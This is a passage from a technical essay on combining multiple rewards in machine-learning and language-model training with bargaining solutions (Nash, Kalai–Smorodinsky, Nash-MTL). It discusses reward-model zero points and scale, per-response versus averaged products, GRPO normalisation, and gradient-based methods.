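The two rules also belong to one family, which Rachmilevitch credits to Joel Sobel. Each rule in the family expresses each party's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain, then maximises a power mean of the two fractions. This mean is calculated by raising both fractions to a power a, averaging them, and raising the result to the power 1/a. At a = 1, the rule maximises the sum of the fractions. As a approaches 0, it becomes Nash's rule. As a falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller fraction matters, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the example, M stays the best policy from a = 1 down to about −1.4. At a = −10, the best outcome is roughly (0.70, 0.65).

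### Three or more parties

With two parties, the line to the ideal point leads to an efficient outcome as long as either party can accept less than it could have had. With three, the only feasible point on the line may be the reference point. Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979) gives an example with two policies, worth (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) to three parties, and a reference point of (0, 0, 0). The ideal point is (1, 1, 1). In any mixture of the policies and the reference point, the third party's value is the sum of the other two, so only the reference point gives all three parties equal fractions of their ideal values. The rule therefore gives everyone 0, although an even mixture of the two policies would give them (0.5, 0.5, 1).

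Roth also proved that no modification of the solution can satisfy all the axioms. In this example, efficiency requires a mixture of the two policies, so the third party gets 1. Enlarging the feasible set to include every outcome with values between 0 and 1 that sum to at most 2 makes the parties interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 2/3. The third party's value falls even though the set expanded and nobody's ideal value changed, which monotonicity forbids.

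The usual remedy is to maximise the smallest fraction instead of requiring all fractions to be equal. This can leave ties. In Roth's example, (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) have the same smallest fraction. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) characterises a version that breaks ties by comparing the next smallest fraction, and so on, which picks (0.5, 0.5, 1). Imai's axioms restrict monotonicity to comparable feasible sets and restore independence when the ideal point doesn't change. An advantage of this version, which the economist Driesen points out, is that no party can gain by destroying some of its own value.

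### Engineering problems with many objectives

The extension to many parties has been useful in Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or money. The method uses a statistical model of the trials so far to choose the next one. In *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019) applied the extension to problems with four, six, eight and nine objectives. With so many objectives, few designs are worse than another on every one. When they fitted a simulation of a building's occupants to nine target figures, this was true of only 55 of the 400 designs they tried. The remaining frontier of 345 designs is too large to help anyone choose, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a single balanced design and needs no weights.

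In their eight-objective problem, they tuned a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, with objectives including accuracy, error, training time and prediction time. They set each reference value at the worst score found on the frontier. Locating those values took many of the trials, and the values were so bad that the smallest fraction rose by only about 1 per cent during the search.

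Binois and colleagues also note that taking the logarithm of one objective moves the solution, just as the square root did with the pie. So they tried a version that replaces each score with its rank among randomly drawn designs, because increasing transformations leave ranks unchanged. In a two-objective test with 5,000 designs, this version selected a design ranked roughly 1,200th best on both objectives. Like the quantile fairness of Alamdari and colleagues, it depends on which alternatives are in the pool.

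*A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, a later chapter by Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), used the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to design an electrical filter with five objectives. Of the 80 designs in the initial sample, 72 were inferior to some other design, compared with 28 of the 70 the search then added. The chapter states that the solution has no axiomatic basis for three or more objectives, overlooking the one Imai gave.

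### Ideal values from learned rewards

In these engineering problems, the ideal point was easy to find. It took one separate search per objective, and the shortest training time found was a real training time. A high score from a learned reward model may not reflect a real gain, because, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains, noise in people's judgements and randomness in training make the model an imperfect proxy for what people want. To find the ideal value, a developer has to push the policy as far as possible towards high scores on that one model. Its errors are easiest to exploit there, because no second reward counts against a response that scores well only because of an error in the first.

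Suppose that training on reward 2 alone produces responses that score 2, although people would like them no better than B's. The developer notices and blocks these responses in the final training, but keeps 2 as the ideal value. The available policies are again A, M and B, so the Nash solution is still M. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (0.67, 0.67) to (0.4, 0.8), because the line now runs towards (1, 2). The first party loses two fifths of its value because of an error in the other party's reward model.

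The Nash product can also be exploited. If the developer fails to block the faulty responses, and they score 0 on reward 1, the Nash solution uses them 29 per cent of the time and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 33 per cent. But only under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does an inflated maximum do harm even when the final policy never produces the responses that inflated it.

An ideal value that is too low also distorts the result. If the separate training run for reward 2 stops at 0.8 when 1 was possible, the solution is (0.77, 0.62), the same as if no outcome could score above 0.8 on reward 2. A sensible precaution is to find each ideal value under the same penalty for straying from the starting model used in the final training, and to have people check the responses that achieve it. The ideal point then depends on the strength of the penalty, and each reward still needs its own training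 run.

### Uses in machine learning

Language model developers seem to have made almost no use of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The study of alternatives to the weighted sum is recent, and *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of ways to merge several objectives into one when aligning language models. *GTAlign* (2025) trains a model on the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's own.

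*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) is more similar to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It trains a language model for groups with different preferences by raising the score of the worst-off group. But it compares the scores themselves instead of fractions of attainable gain, so the units matter. In the example, both methods initially choose the same point because both ideal values are 1. If someone doubles all the scores on reward 1, however, maximising the lower score leads to (0.4, 0.8) in the original units, and the first party does worse only because its scores were doubled.

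Outside language models, *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats groups of people affected by a prediction system as bargainers. It maximises the smallest relative improvement that any group receives, and shows that this corresponds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A closely related method is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) describes as a way to steer a generator of crystal structures towards several goals. This method minimises the largest weighted distance from the ideal point. If each weight is 1 divided by the party's largest possible gain, the distance is 1 minus the fraction of that gain the party receives, so minimising the largest distance also maximises the smallest fraction. Developers who use this method could therefore get the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by choosing those weights,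 provided they trust their ideal values.

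## Do reward models learned from comparisons have a meaningful zero?

Comparison data do not determine the zero of a reward model's scores. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged, so a product of raw scores measures gains from an arbitrary point. The data do determine the scale of the scores, but that scale reflects how consistently people choose, which is different from how much they care.

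### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry model converts two scores into a probability. If responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x have scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the probability that a person prefers y₁ is

1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula depends only on the gap g, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The constant can even be a different number C(x) for each prompt x, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. For example, adding 50 to the score of every answer to a cooking question and subtracting 50 from the score of every answer to a legal question would leave the model's predictions for every comparison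 unchanged.

This freedom is harmless when there is only one reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same best policy. With the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

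where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding C(x) multiplies this quantity by e^(C(x)/β) for every response to the prompt. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so the extra factor cancels. It also cancels for a weighted sum of rewards, because a weighted sum of functions of the prompt is just another function of the prompt. Developers who add rewards have therefore never needed a zero.

Many reward models are given a zero anyway. Rafailov and colleagues mention the practice of shifting scores to average zero, which makes training less noisy. Their own method trains the policy directly on comparisons and treats β times the logarithm of (new probability / starting probability) as the reward. A response then scores zero if training has left its probability unchanged. Both conventions set a zero, but neither derives it from people's choices between responses.

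The level of reward models' scores varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in six models' scores lay between prompts, and the rest between responses to the same prompt. For human ratings on the same prompts, the share between prompts was about zero. The lack of a fixed zero in comparisons can't be the whole explanation, since three of the six models learned from ratings, which do fix a level.

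### What sets the scale

We can turn the formula round to find the gap from the share p of people who prefer the better response:

g = log(p / (1 − p)).

If 73 per cent of raters prefer one response to another, the gap between the two scores is about 1.0, and if 95 per cent do, it is about 2.9. The comparisons therefore fix the scale of the scores, though not their zero. Multiplying every score by 10 would turn a predicted 73 per cent into more than 99.99 per cent, which would not fit the data.

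But a gap can be large either because a person cares a lot or because they choose consistently. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, model a person's choice as depending on the true difference in reward plus random noise, and show that comparisons reveal only the difference divided by the size of the noise. Someone who cares twice as much but chooses twice as erratically makes the same choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which estimates how much weight a user gives to each of several rewards, has the same ambiguity and removes it by requiring the weights to sum to 1, a convention that sets the units and can't be inferred from the choices.

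This makes the product's scale invariance useful. Suppose labellers agree 95 per cent of the time about which answer is better formatted, and 73 per cent of the time about which has the better tone. A plain sum counts a typical improvement in formatting almost three times as much as one in tone. But people may care more about tone and disagree about what sounds right. Hiring more careful labellers for tone would increase its influence on the sum, even though nobody's priorities had changed. The product would rank policies the same way before and after, as long as the reference point stayed fixed at the same response.

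However, the product cancels only a factor that multiplies the whole reward. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements similar gaps. If both fall under one helpfulness reward, multiplying that reward by another doesn't restore the difference in importance. They add that most datasets contain only one label for each pair of responses, so the agreement rate for any particular pair is unknown.

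To remedy this, they ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that it took 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with a mean squared error 56 per cent lower than that of a model trained only on the choices.

These amounts supply a unit but still no zero. A payment measures the difference between two responses, so adding C(x) to both responses' scores doesn't change it. The product needs a zero but not a unit, so these amounts help the sum more. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) makes a similar point about two people who want the same indivisible item. If their scores are the amounts they would pay, a rule that ignores scale has to treat them alike even when one would pay far more, while the sum measures economic surplus. A developer who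 trusts such amounts has less reason to multiply scores instead of adding them.

### Averages and single responses

How much harm the arbitrary constants do depends on whether the developer averages before multiplying.

Suppose the developer first averages each reward over prompts and responses, then multiplies the averages. The policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so C(x) raises every policy's value by the same number, the average of C(x) over prompts. Each reward then has one unknown constant instead of thousands. If the reference value is also an average over those prompts, such as the starting model's value, it rises by the same number and the gain doesn't change.

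The constants don't collapse if the developer multiplies the two scores of each response. Writing C₁ and C₂ for the constants on one prompt, the product is

(r₁ + C₁)(r₂ + C₂) = r₁r₂ + C₂r₁ + C₁r₂ + C₁C₂.

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt. The two middle terms are a weighted sum of the rewards, in which each reward's weight is the other reward's arbitrary constant. If the constants are large, the product ranks responses almost as this weighted sum would, with weights that nobody chose and that change from prompt to prompt. A negative constant gives the other reward a negative weight.

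For example, suppose two prompts are equally common, and A, M and B are each a single response available for both. The reward model for reward 1 happens to add 2 to its scores on the first prompt and subtract 2 on the second.

| Scores | Products for A, M, B | Highest product |
|---|---|---|
| Original, either prompt | 0, 0.48, 0 | M |
| First prompt, reward 1 plus 2 | 0, 1.68, 2 | B |
| Second prompt, reward 1 minus 2 | 0, −0.72, −2 | A |

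The two constants average zero, so they don't affect a product of averages, and M remains the best response to both prompts. Multiplying the rewards separately for each response selects B on the first prompt and A on the second. In the original scores, this policy gets (0.5, 0.5), which is worse than M on both rewards. The distorted model and the original predict every comparison equally well. Adding a constant to keep all the factors positive, as one method for combining groups' rewards does, prevents the reversal on the second prompt, but choosing the constant then amounts to choosing a reference point.

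Differences in noise have the opposite effect. If people choose more consistently on some prompts, the scores there are multiplied by a larger factor. The response with the highest product on each prompt stays the same, provided the reference value is scaled too. Averaging scores across prompts first protects against arbitrary constants, but it gives more weight to prompts with more consistent labels.

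### Measuring from a reference response

Subtracting the score of a reference response y₀ to the same prompt removes the constant C(x), which appears in both scores. The difference r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) is the log-odds that a person would prefer y to y₀, which a developer can check by asking people to compare the two responses.

The comparisons don't determine which response to use as the reference, though, and as with any reference point, the choice can decide the outcome. Wang and colleagues, who subtract a reference score before applying a log-sigmoid function, treat the reference as a setting for the developer to choose. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". A refusal isn't a suitable standard for helpfulness, so for that they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores.

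Subtracting a reference score can also discard useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had six reward models score four responses to each of 378 prompts, kept the top 30 per cent of all the responses, and looked up their human helpfulness ratings. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of twelve reference responses. The order within each prompt stayed the same, but the selected responses were rated 0.07 to 0.33 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. So the models' score levels had carried some information about which prompts had better responses, even though training on comparisons alone doesn't require this. The size of the loss depended on which language model wrote the reference responses. The loss matters more for selecting training data across prompts than for comparing responses to the same prompt.

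Another solution is to collect data that include a zero point. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) lets labellers reject every response they are shown, and defines the score of rejection as zero. A response's score is then the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting everything, so a positive score means people would usually accept it. The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had a label for "neither response is valid", but its developers used the label only to filter out bad examples.

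This zero depends on how often rejections appear in the training data. Doubling their relative frequency would lower every score by log 2, or about 0.69, so Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the data. The zero also depends on the labellers' standards. A group that rejects more readily than another has a higher reference value, so the Nash solution favours it.

### Distortions beyond scale and shift

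A distortion that changes the relative sizes of the gaps within one reward can move both bargaining solutions, as the square root did in the pie example. Passing a reward model's output through a sigmoid, a curve that flattens out near 0 and 1, causes this kind of distortion. Scores of 0, 2 and 4 become about 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so the second gain of 2 becomes only about a quarter as large as the first. Rewards written by hand have the same problem. A programmer who wants a robot arm to reach an object might penalise the distance to it or the square of the distance, and both versions rank positions in the same order but space them differently.

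*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with costs instead of rewards. Two parties must agree on a number x between 0 and 1. The first wants 0 and has a cost of x². The second wants 1 and has a cost of (1 − x)². If they don't agree, each has a cost of 1. The situation is symmetric, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both x = 1/2. If the first party's cost is squared to x⁴, it still prefers smaller numbers, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.596 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.618. Squaring lowers the first party's cost at x = 1/2 from 0.25 to about 0.06, so that party looks nearly satisfied there and gets less of what it wants.

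This isn't necessarily a mistake. In Nash's theory, scores come from people's choices between lotteries, and *Rational Bargaining* explains that such choices determine the scores up to a positive affine transformation. A party with a cost of x² would find a coin toss between x = 0 and x = 1 as bad as x = 0.71 for certain, while for a party with a cost of x⁴ the equivalent is x = 0.84. The two parties have different attitudes to risk, and the rules are meant to respond to that. But reward models don't usually learn from choices between lotteries. Bradley–Terry training instead assumes that the log-odds of a choice are proportional to the difference in reward. If that assumption is wrong, the scores may be a nonlinear transformation of what people value.

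### Bargaining from directions alone

Gupta and colleagues study a mediator that has no scores and can learn only the direction in which each party would most like to move from any proposed outcome, which it can estimate by asking for simple comparisons. They prove that no procedure of this kind can find the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every problem. In the example, the first party wants to move towards 0 whether its cost function is x² or x⁴, and the second always wants to move towards 1. The mediator gets the same answers in both problems, so it has to propose the same x, but the correct solutions differ.

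Adding the preferred directions, each with length 1, also fails because in the example they cancel at every x between 0 and 1, so the mediator stays where it started. Gupta and colleagues therefore multiply each direction by the distance to that party's favourite outcome. At x, the first party's direction then points towards 0 with length x, and the second's points towards 1 with length 1 − x. They cancel at 1/2 for both versions of the first party's cost. The procedure, called the direction-based bargaining solution (DiBS), repeats such steps until the weighted directions cancel.

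Applying any increasing function to a party's cost doesn't change the party's favourite outcome or preferred directions, so it can't affect the result. The proof that the steps converge makes the stronger assumption that the costs are smooth and strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. The mediator also has to know each party's favourite outcome. Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds if the pulls balance at only one point.

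DiBS doesn't use a reference point, so it doesn't ensure that everyone does better than they would with no agreement. It also replaces arbitrary units of score with units of distance between outcomes. Gupta and colleagues defend this by arguing that all parties share the same space of outcomes. But if the parties in the example described their options by z = x² instead of x, the pulls would balance at z = 1/2, where x is about 0.71. For a language model, the distance might be between settings of its billions of parameters, and very different settings can produce the same behaviour.

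In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues arranged ten agents in a plane and then squared the scores of five of them. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions shifted in favour of those five, but the DiBS solution didn't change. The Nash solution shifted because, with reference values of zero, squaring an agent's score doubles its exponent in the product, as if that agent were counted twice.

Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, adapted DiBS to neural networks, whose training losses aren't convex. They proved a weaker form of convergence, in which a subsequence of the steps approaches a point where no small change helps every task at once. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with the usual rewards, a method based on Nash's rule completed 97 per cent of the tasks and their method 89 per cent. They then distorted the reward for one task,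 for example by raising it to the fourth power. In all three tests with a distorted reward, training with the Nash method became unstable and broke down, while their method completed between 70 and 92 per cent of the tasks.

These distortions were extreme, and a breakdown in training is a different failure from an unfair compromise. The robot experiments also used a simplified version of DiBS that takes one step at a time and gives every task's direction the same length. This version uses the plain sum of directions, which Gupta and colleagues had rejected as unfair. The results therefore support ignoring the size of each task's reward but don't test the distance weighting.

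## At which stage of training is the product taken?

A developer can multiply rewards at three stages of training, and the results differ:

- The *per-response product* multiplies the scores of each response and then averages the products.
- The *product of averages* averages each reward over all the policy's responses and then multiplies the averages. This is the Nash product of the earlier sections, where a policy's value is its average score.
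- The *per-update product* multiplies the small improvements that a single training step brings to each reward.

### Multiplying before or after averaging

In the example of A, M and B, M has both the highest per-response product and the highest product of averages. Suppose M isn't available, and the best compromise is a weaker policy, L. L's responses always score (0.4, 0.4), A's (1, 0) and B's (0, 1).

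| Policy | Values | Per-response product | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Coin toss between A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 |

A developer who multiplies before averaging ends up with L, while one who averages first ends up with the coin toss. Fan and colleagues use almost the same example to argue for multiplying first. The coin toss is fair to the two parties only on average, because each toss leaves one of them with nothing.

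The two products differ by exactly the covariance of the scores:

average of (r₁ × r₂) = V₁ × V₂ + covariance of r₁ and r₂.

The covariance is positive if responses that score well on one reward also tend to score well on the other. For the coin toss it is −0.25, which cancels the product of averages. Multiplying before averaging therefore favours policies that combine both qualities in the same response.

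When OpenAI multiplies helpfulness by safety, it needs to do so for each answer before averaging. If it averaged first, a dangerous answer to one prompt could be offset by a safe but useless answer to another. In other cases only the averages matter. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes thousands of videos a day, and cares about its average speed and power use, with a patient who will have a treatment only once and gains nothing if outcomes balance out across other patients.

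In research on reinforcement learning with several objectives, averaging first is said to give the *scalarised expected return*, and multiplying first the *expected scalarised return*. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), the first is more common in reinforcement learning and the second in game theory. The two are equal for a weighted sum, so developers who add rewards don't need to choose between them.

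Developers who multiply first also have to decide whether to average the products, their square roots or their logarithms. Suppose half of one policy's responses have a product of 0.9 and half have 0.1, while another policy's responses all have 0.4. The first policy has the higher average product, 0.5 against 0.4. But the second has the higher average logarithm, log 0.4 against log 0.3. The choice doesn't matter for the product of averages, because each policy has only one such product, and taking its square root or logarithm doesn't change which policy has the largest.

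When an AI agent takes many actions in one task, the developer can also choose whether to multiply the scores for each action or the totals for the whole task. Mertens and colleagues illustrate the difference with three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances. On the worst task, the most skilled worker absorbs a dose of about 17.5 a day. Harm from a single day's exposure rises steeply around a dose of 25, so a rule applied day by day allows the employer to give this worker the worst task every day. But over 30 days the doses add up to 525, and harm from a month's exposure rises steeply around 400. Mertens and colleagues argue that an employer should consider both timescales at once, and that existing methods handle only one.

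### Training on the product of averages

The per-response product is a single number for each response, so a developer can use it like any other reward. The product of averages is harder to train on because it isn't defined for a single response, and each response's contribution to it depends on the scores of the policy's other responses.

The solution is to work with gradients. The gradient of a value, written ∇V, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the value rises fastest. Maximising the product of gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, whose gradient is

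∇V₁ / (V₁ − d₁) + ∇V₂ / (V₂ − d₂).

At any moment, training follows a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is 1 divided by that reward's current gain. The weights change as the policy improves, and the reward with the smallest gain, measured in its own units, gets the largest weight.

For example, suppose the reference point is (0, 0) and a policy mixes A and M equally, with values of (0.9, 0.3). The weights are 1.11 and 3.33, which give A a weighted sum of 1.11 and M a weighted sum of 2.89, so training moves towards M. At M the weights are 1.25 and 1.67, and the weighted sums are 1.25 for A, 2 for M and 1.67 for B. M now has the highest weighted sum, so training stays there.

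*Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2021) turns this into a procedure. Each step uses one batch of samples to estimate the values and calculate the weights, and another to estimate the gradient of the weighted sum.

The weak point is dividing by an estimate. Suppose a reward's true gain is 0.1, so its weight should be 10, but the developer knows the gain only to within 0.05. The estimated gain could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, which would give a weight between 20 and about 7. These errors don't cancel out. If estimates of 0.05 and 0.15 are equally likely, the average weight is 13.3, a third too high. Bai and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate has a bias of this kind, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

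Because of this bias, the number of samples that Bai and colleagues needed to get within ε of the best result grew like 1/ε⁴, so halving the error took sixteen times as many. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) reduced this to 1/ε², so halving the error takes only four times as many, which matches the best possible rate for a single reward. Its algorithm usually calculates the weights from a small batch. Occasionally, at random, it draws a large batch, measures how much the weights change between half of that batch and all of it, and adds this change, scaled up to make up for how rarely it does this. On average, the result equals what a large batch would have given every time, but the algorithm needs only a small fraction of the samples.

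Ganesh and Aggarwal also prove that the simpler method achieves the same rate if the function that combines the values is smooth enough. The logarithm is, but only if every gain stays above some fixed positive minimum. A developer who uses the starting model as the reference point violates this condition immediately, because at the start of training every gain is zero and the weights are infinite. The raw product fares no better. Its gradient is

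(V₂ − d₂) ∇V₁ + (V₁ − d₁) ∇V₂,

which is zero when both gains are zero, so training never gets going. If both gains are slightly negative, following this gradient makes both values worse, because two larger losses have a larger product.

Fan and colleagues avoid zeros by adding a small constant λ to each total before taking the logarithm. Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, who train a network to solve a physics equation, replace each gain g with the *softplus* function

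log(1 + e^(κg)) / κ,

which is always positive and is almost equal to g when g is large. With their setting of κ = 5, a gain of zero gets a weight of about 3.6 instead of infinity, and a gain of 0.1 gets about 3.2 instead of 10.

Both remedies make the result depend on the rewards' units again. Adding λ is the same as lowering every reference value by λ points, and a point means something different for each reward. If one reward's scores and reference value grow tenfold, λ becomes ten times smaller relative to that reward's gains but not relative to the others'. The softplus has the same problem, since κ sets how large a gain has to be before the function treats it as large. To keep the units from mattering, a developer would have to set λ or κ separately for each reward. In the tenfold example, that reward's λ would have to be ten times larger, or its κ ten times smaller.

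### Do the units still cancel?

Other parts of the training objective can also break scale invariance, in particular the penalty for straying from the starting model. Multiplying reward 1 by 10 makes every product ten times as large but leaves the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 10.

Suppose the starting model gives responses A, M and B equal probability, the reward is the per-response product, and the penalty strength is β = 0.5. M's product is 0.48, so the earlier formula for the best policy under a penalty gives it 57 per cent of the probability. Multiplying reward 1 by ten raises M's product to 4.8 and its probability to 99.99 per cent. The ranking of the responses stays the same, but the policy moves much further from the starting model.

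Taking the logarithm of the product solves this. Multiplying reward 1 by 10 then adds log 10 to every response's score, and a constant added to every score cancels. The same applies to the product of averages. The penalty also becomes easier to interpret. With β = 0.1, one extra unit of divergence from the starting model is worthwhile only if the product rises by at least 10.5 per cent, whatever units the rewards are in. However, if a response scores zero on either reward, the logarithm of its product is minus infinity, so the policy can never produce it.

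Another solution is built into a popular training method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). As Liu and colleagues describe it, GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. The table shows the effect on the per-response products of A, M and B if these three responses form the group.

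| Scores | Products | Minus the average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0.48, 0 | −0.16, 0.32, −0.16 | −0.58, 1.15, −0.58 |
| Reward 1 times 10 | 0, 4.8, 0 | −1.6, 3.2, −1.6 | −0.58, 1.15, −0.58 |
| Reward 1 plus 1 | 0, 1.08, 1 | −0.69, 0.39, 0.31 | −1.15, 0.64, 0.51 |

The division removes the factor of 10, so the balance with the penalty stays the same, as long as the developer applies the penalty separately from the scores. But subtracting the average doesn't undo a shift, because GRPO subtracts it after the rewards have been multiplied, and by then the shift has changed the products by different amounts.

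Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. Liu and colleagues mention that Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 do this to avoid a bias related to question difficulty. With these versions, a raw product combined with a penalty depends on the units again.

The division also discards information. In a group of two responses, scores of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as scores of 0 and 2: −0.71 and 0.71. Liu and colleagues therefore propose dividing each reward by its own standard deviation and then adding the results. This also cancels the units, but it weights the rewards differently than the Nash product does. A reward gets a large weight if its scores vary little within the group, even if the policy is already doing very well on it.

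### Multiplying the gains of a single update

The per-update product comes from *multi-task learning*, in which one neural network learns several tasks, each with its own measure of error, or *loss*. Training has to combine the gradients of these losses into one update, and the longest gradient can easily dominate a plain sum. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat the choice of update as a bargaining problem and call their method Nash-MTL.

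In Nash-MTL, the tasks are the parties, and the feasible outcomes are all updates up to a certain length. The reference point is the current network, with no update. If gᵢ points in the direction that improves task i fastest, and Δ is the update, the task's gain is approximately gᵢ · Δ, which is the length of gᵢ times the distance Δ moves in the direction of gᵢ. Nash-MTL chooses the Δ with the largest product of gains.

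To find it, take the logarithm of the product. Its gradient with respect to Δ is the sum of the gᵢ, each divided by gᵢ · Δ. Lengthening the update increases every gain, so the best update has the maximum length, and only its direction remains to be chosen. In the best direction, the gradient points the same way as Δ, since otherwise turning Δ slightly would increase the product. Up to its length, the update is therefore

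Δ = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …, where αᵢ = 1 / (gᵢ · Δ).

Each weight is again 1 divided by a gain, but the gain is now measured over the current step instead of since the start of training. Substituting the formula for Δ into the formula for the weights gives one equation per task. Navon and colleagues write these equations together as GᵀGα = 1/α, where the columns of G are the gradients, and solve them approximately.

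Suppose two tasks have gradients at right angles, with lengths of 10 and 1. Moving along one gradient does not affect the other task, so the equations reduce to 100α₁ = 1/α₁ and α₂ = 1/α₂. The weights are therefore 0.1 and 1, and the update moves equally far in both directions. If every update has a length of 1, the first task can gain at most 10 and the second at most 1. Nash-MTL gives them 7.07 and 0.71, or 71 per cent of the maximum each. A plain sum would give them 9.95 and 0.10, or 99.5 per cent of the maximum for the first task and 10 per cent for the second.

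With two tasks, Nash-MTL amounts to scaling both gradients to the same length and adding them. Equal lengths make the problem symmetrical, so efficiency, symmetry and invariance determine the answer, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would choose the same update. The choice of rule starts to matter with three tasks. Suppose three gradients have length 1, two of them point in almost the same direction, and the third is at right angles to both. Adding them gives an update that moves twice as far in the shared direction as in the third. With Nash-MTL the ratio is only 1.41, because each of the two similar tasks already benefits from the other's gradient.

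Much of the benefit seems to come from cancelling the units. Navon and colleagues trained a network to predict 11 properties of molecules and compared it with separate networks for each property. On average, performance was 178 per cent worse with a plain sum of losses and 62 per cent worse with Nash-MTL. Simply adding the logarithms of the losses, which cancels the units but ignores how the gradients interact, gave 78 per cent. (This baseline multiplies losses, not gains. Its weights are 1 divided by the loss, so it favours the tasks that are already going well.)

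### Small bargains and the path of training

Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its gradient, so shifts, like changes of scale, don't affect the per-update product. There is also no need to choose a reference point, because each step uses the current model. Applying an increasing function to a policy's value makes no difference either, because it changes only the gradient's length. But transforming the individual scores before averaging them can change the gradient's direction, so the distorted rewards in the robot experiments of Murthy and colleagues could still affect the Nash method.

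The drawback is that the result depends on where training starts and which route it takes. Suppose, in the example of A, M and B, that the two values are themselves the model's parameters, so each update can move directly to any nearby point in the feasible set. The gradients are at right angles, so every update raises both values equally until training reaches the frontier. Training ends at (0.67, 0.67) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (0.875, 0.375) if it starts from (0.5, 0). The product of averages is highest at M in both cases, even if the starting point is used as the reference point. A series of small bargains isn't equivalent to one large bargain, because the gains from earlier steps aren't counted in later ones.

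The end point also depends on the choice of parameters. If the first parameter were half of the first value, each update would raise that value twice as fast as the other, and training from (0, 0) would end at (0.86, 0.43). Navon and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some of the models produced during training get ever closer to a point where no small change improves every task, but they don't prove that this point is fair.

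Nash-MTL also needs a separate gradient for every task at each step. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, it took 40.7 seconds per episode, compared with 7.3 for ordinary training. Updating the task weights only once every 100 steps reduced this to 7.9 seconds but lowered the success rate from 91 to 87 per cent. In reinforcement learning, when a reward has almost stopped improving, its measured gradient is mostly noise, and scaling it up to the length of the others magnifies that noise.

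Later papers have adapted or tested the method. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) gives the tasks unequal bargaining power, learned from how much each task helps the main one. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) uses the same equations to merge parts of a network. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* tests nine methods, including Nash-MTL, on language models.

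### How hard is it to find the best policy?

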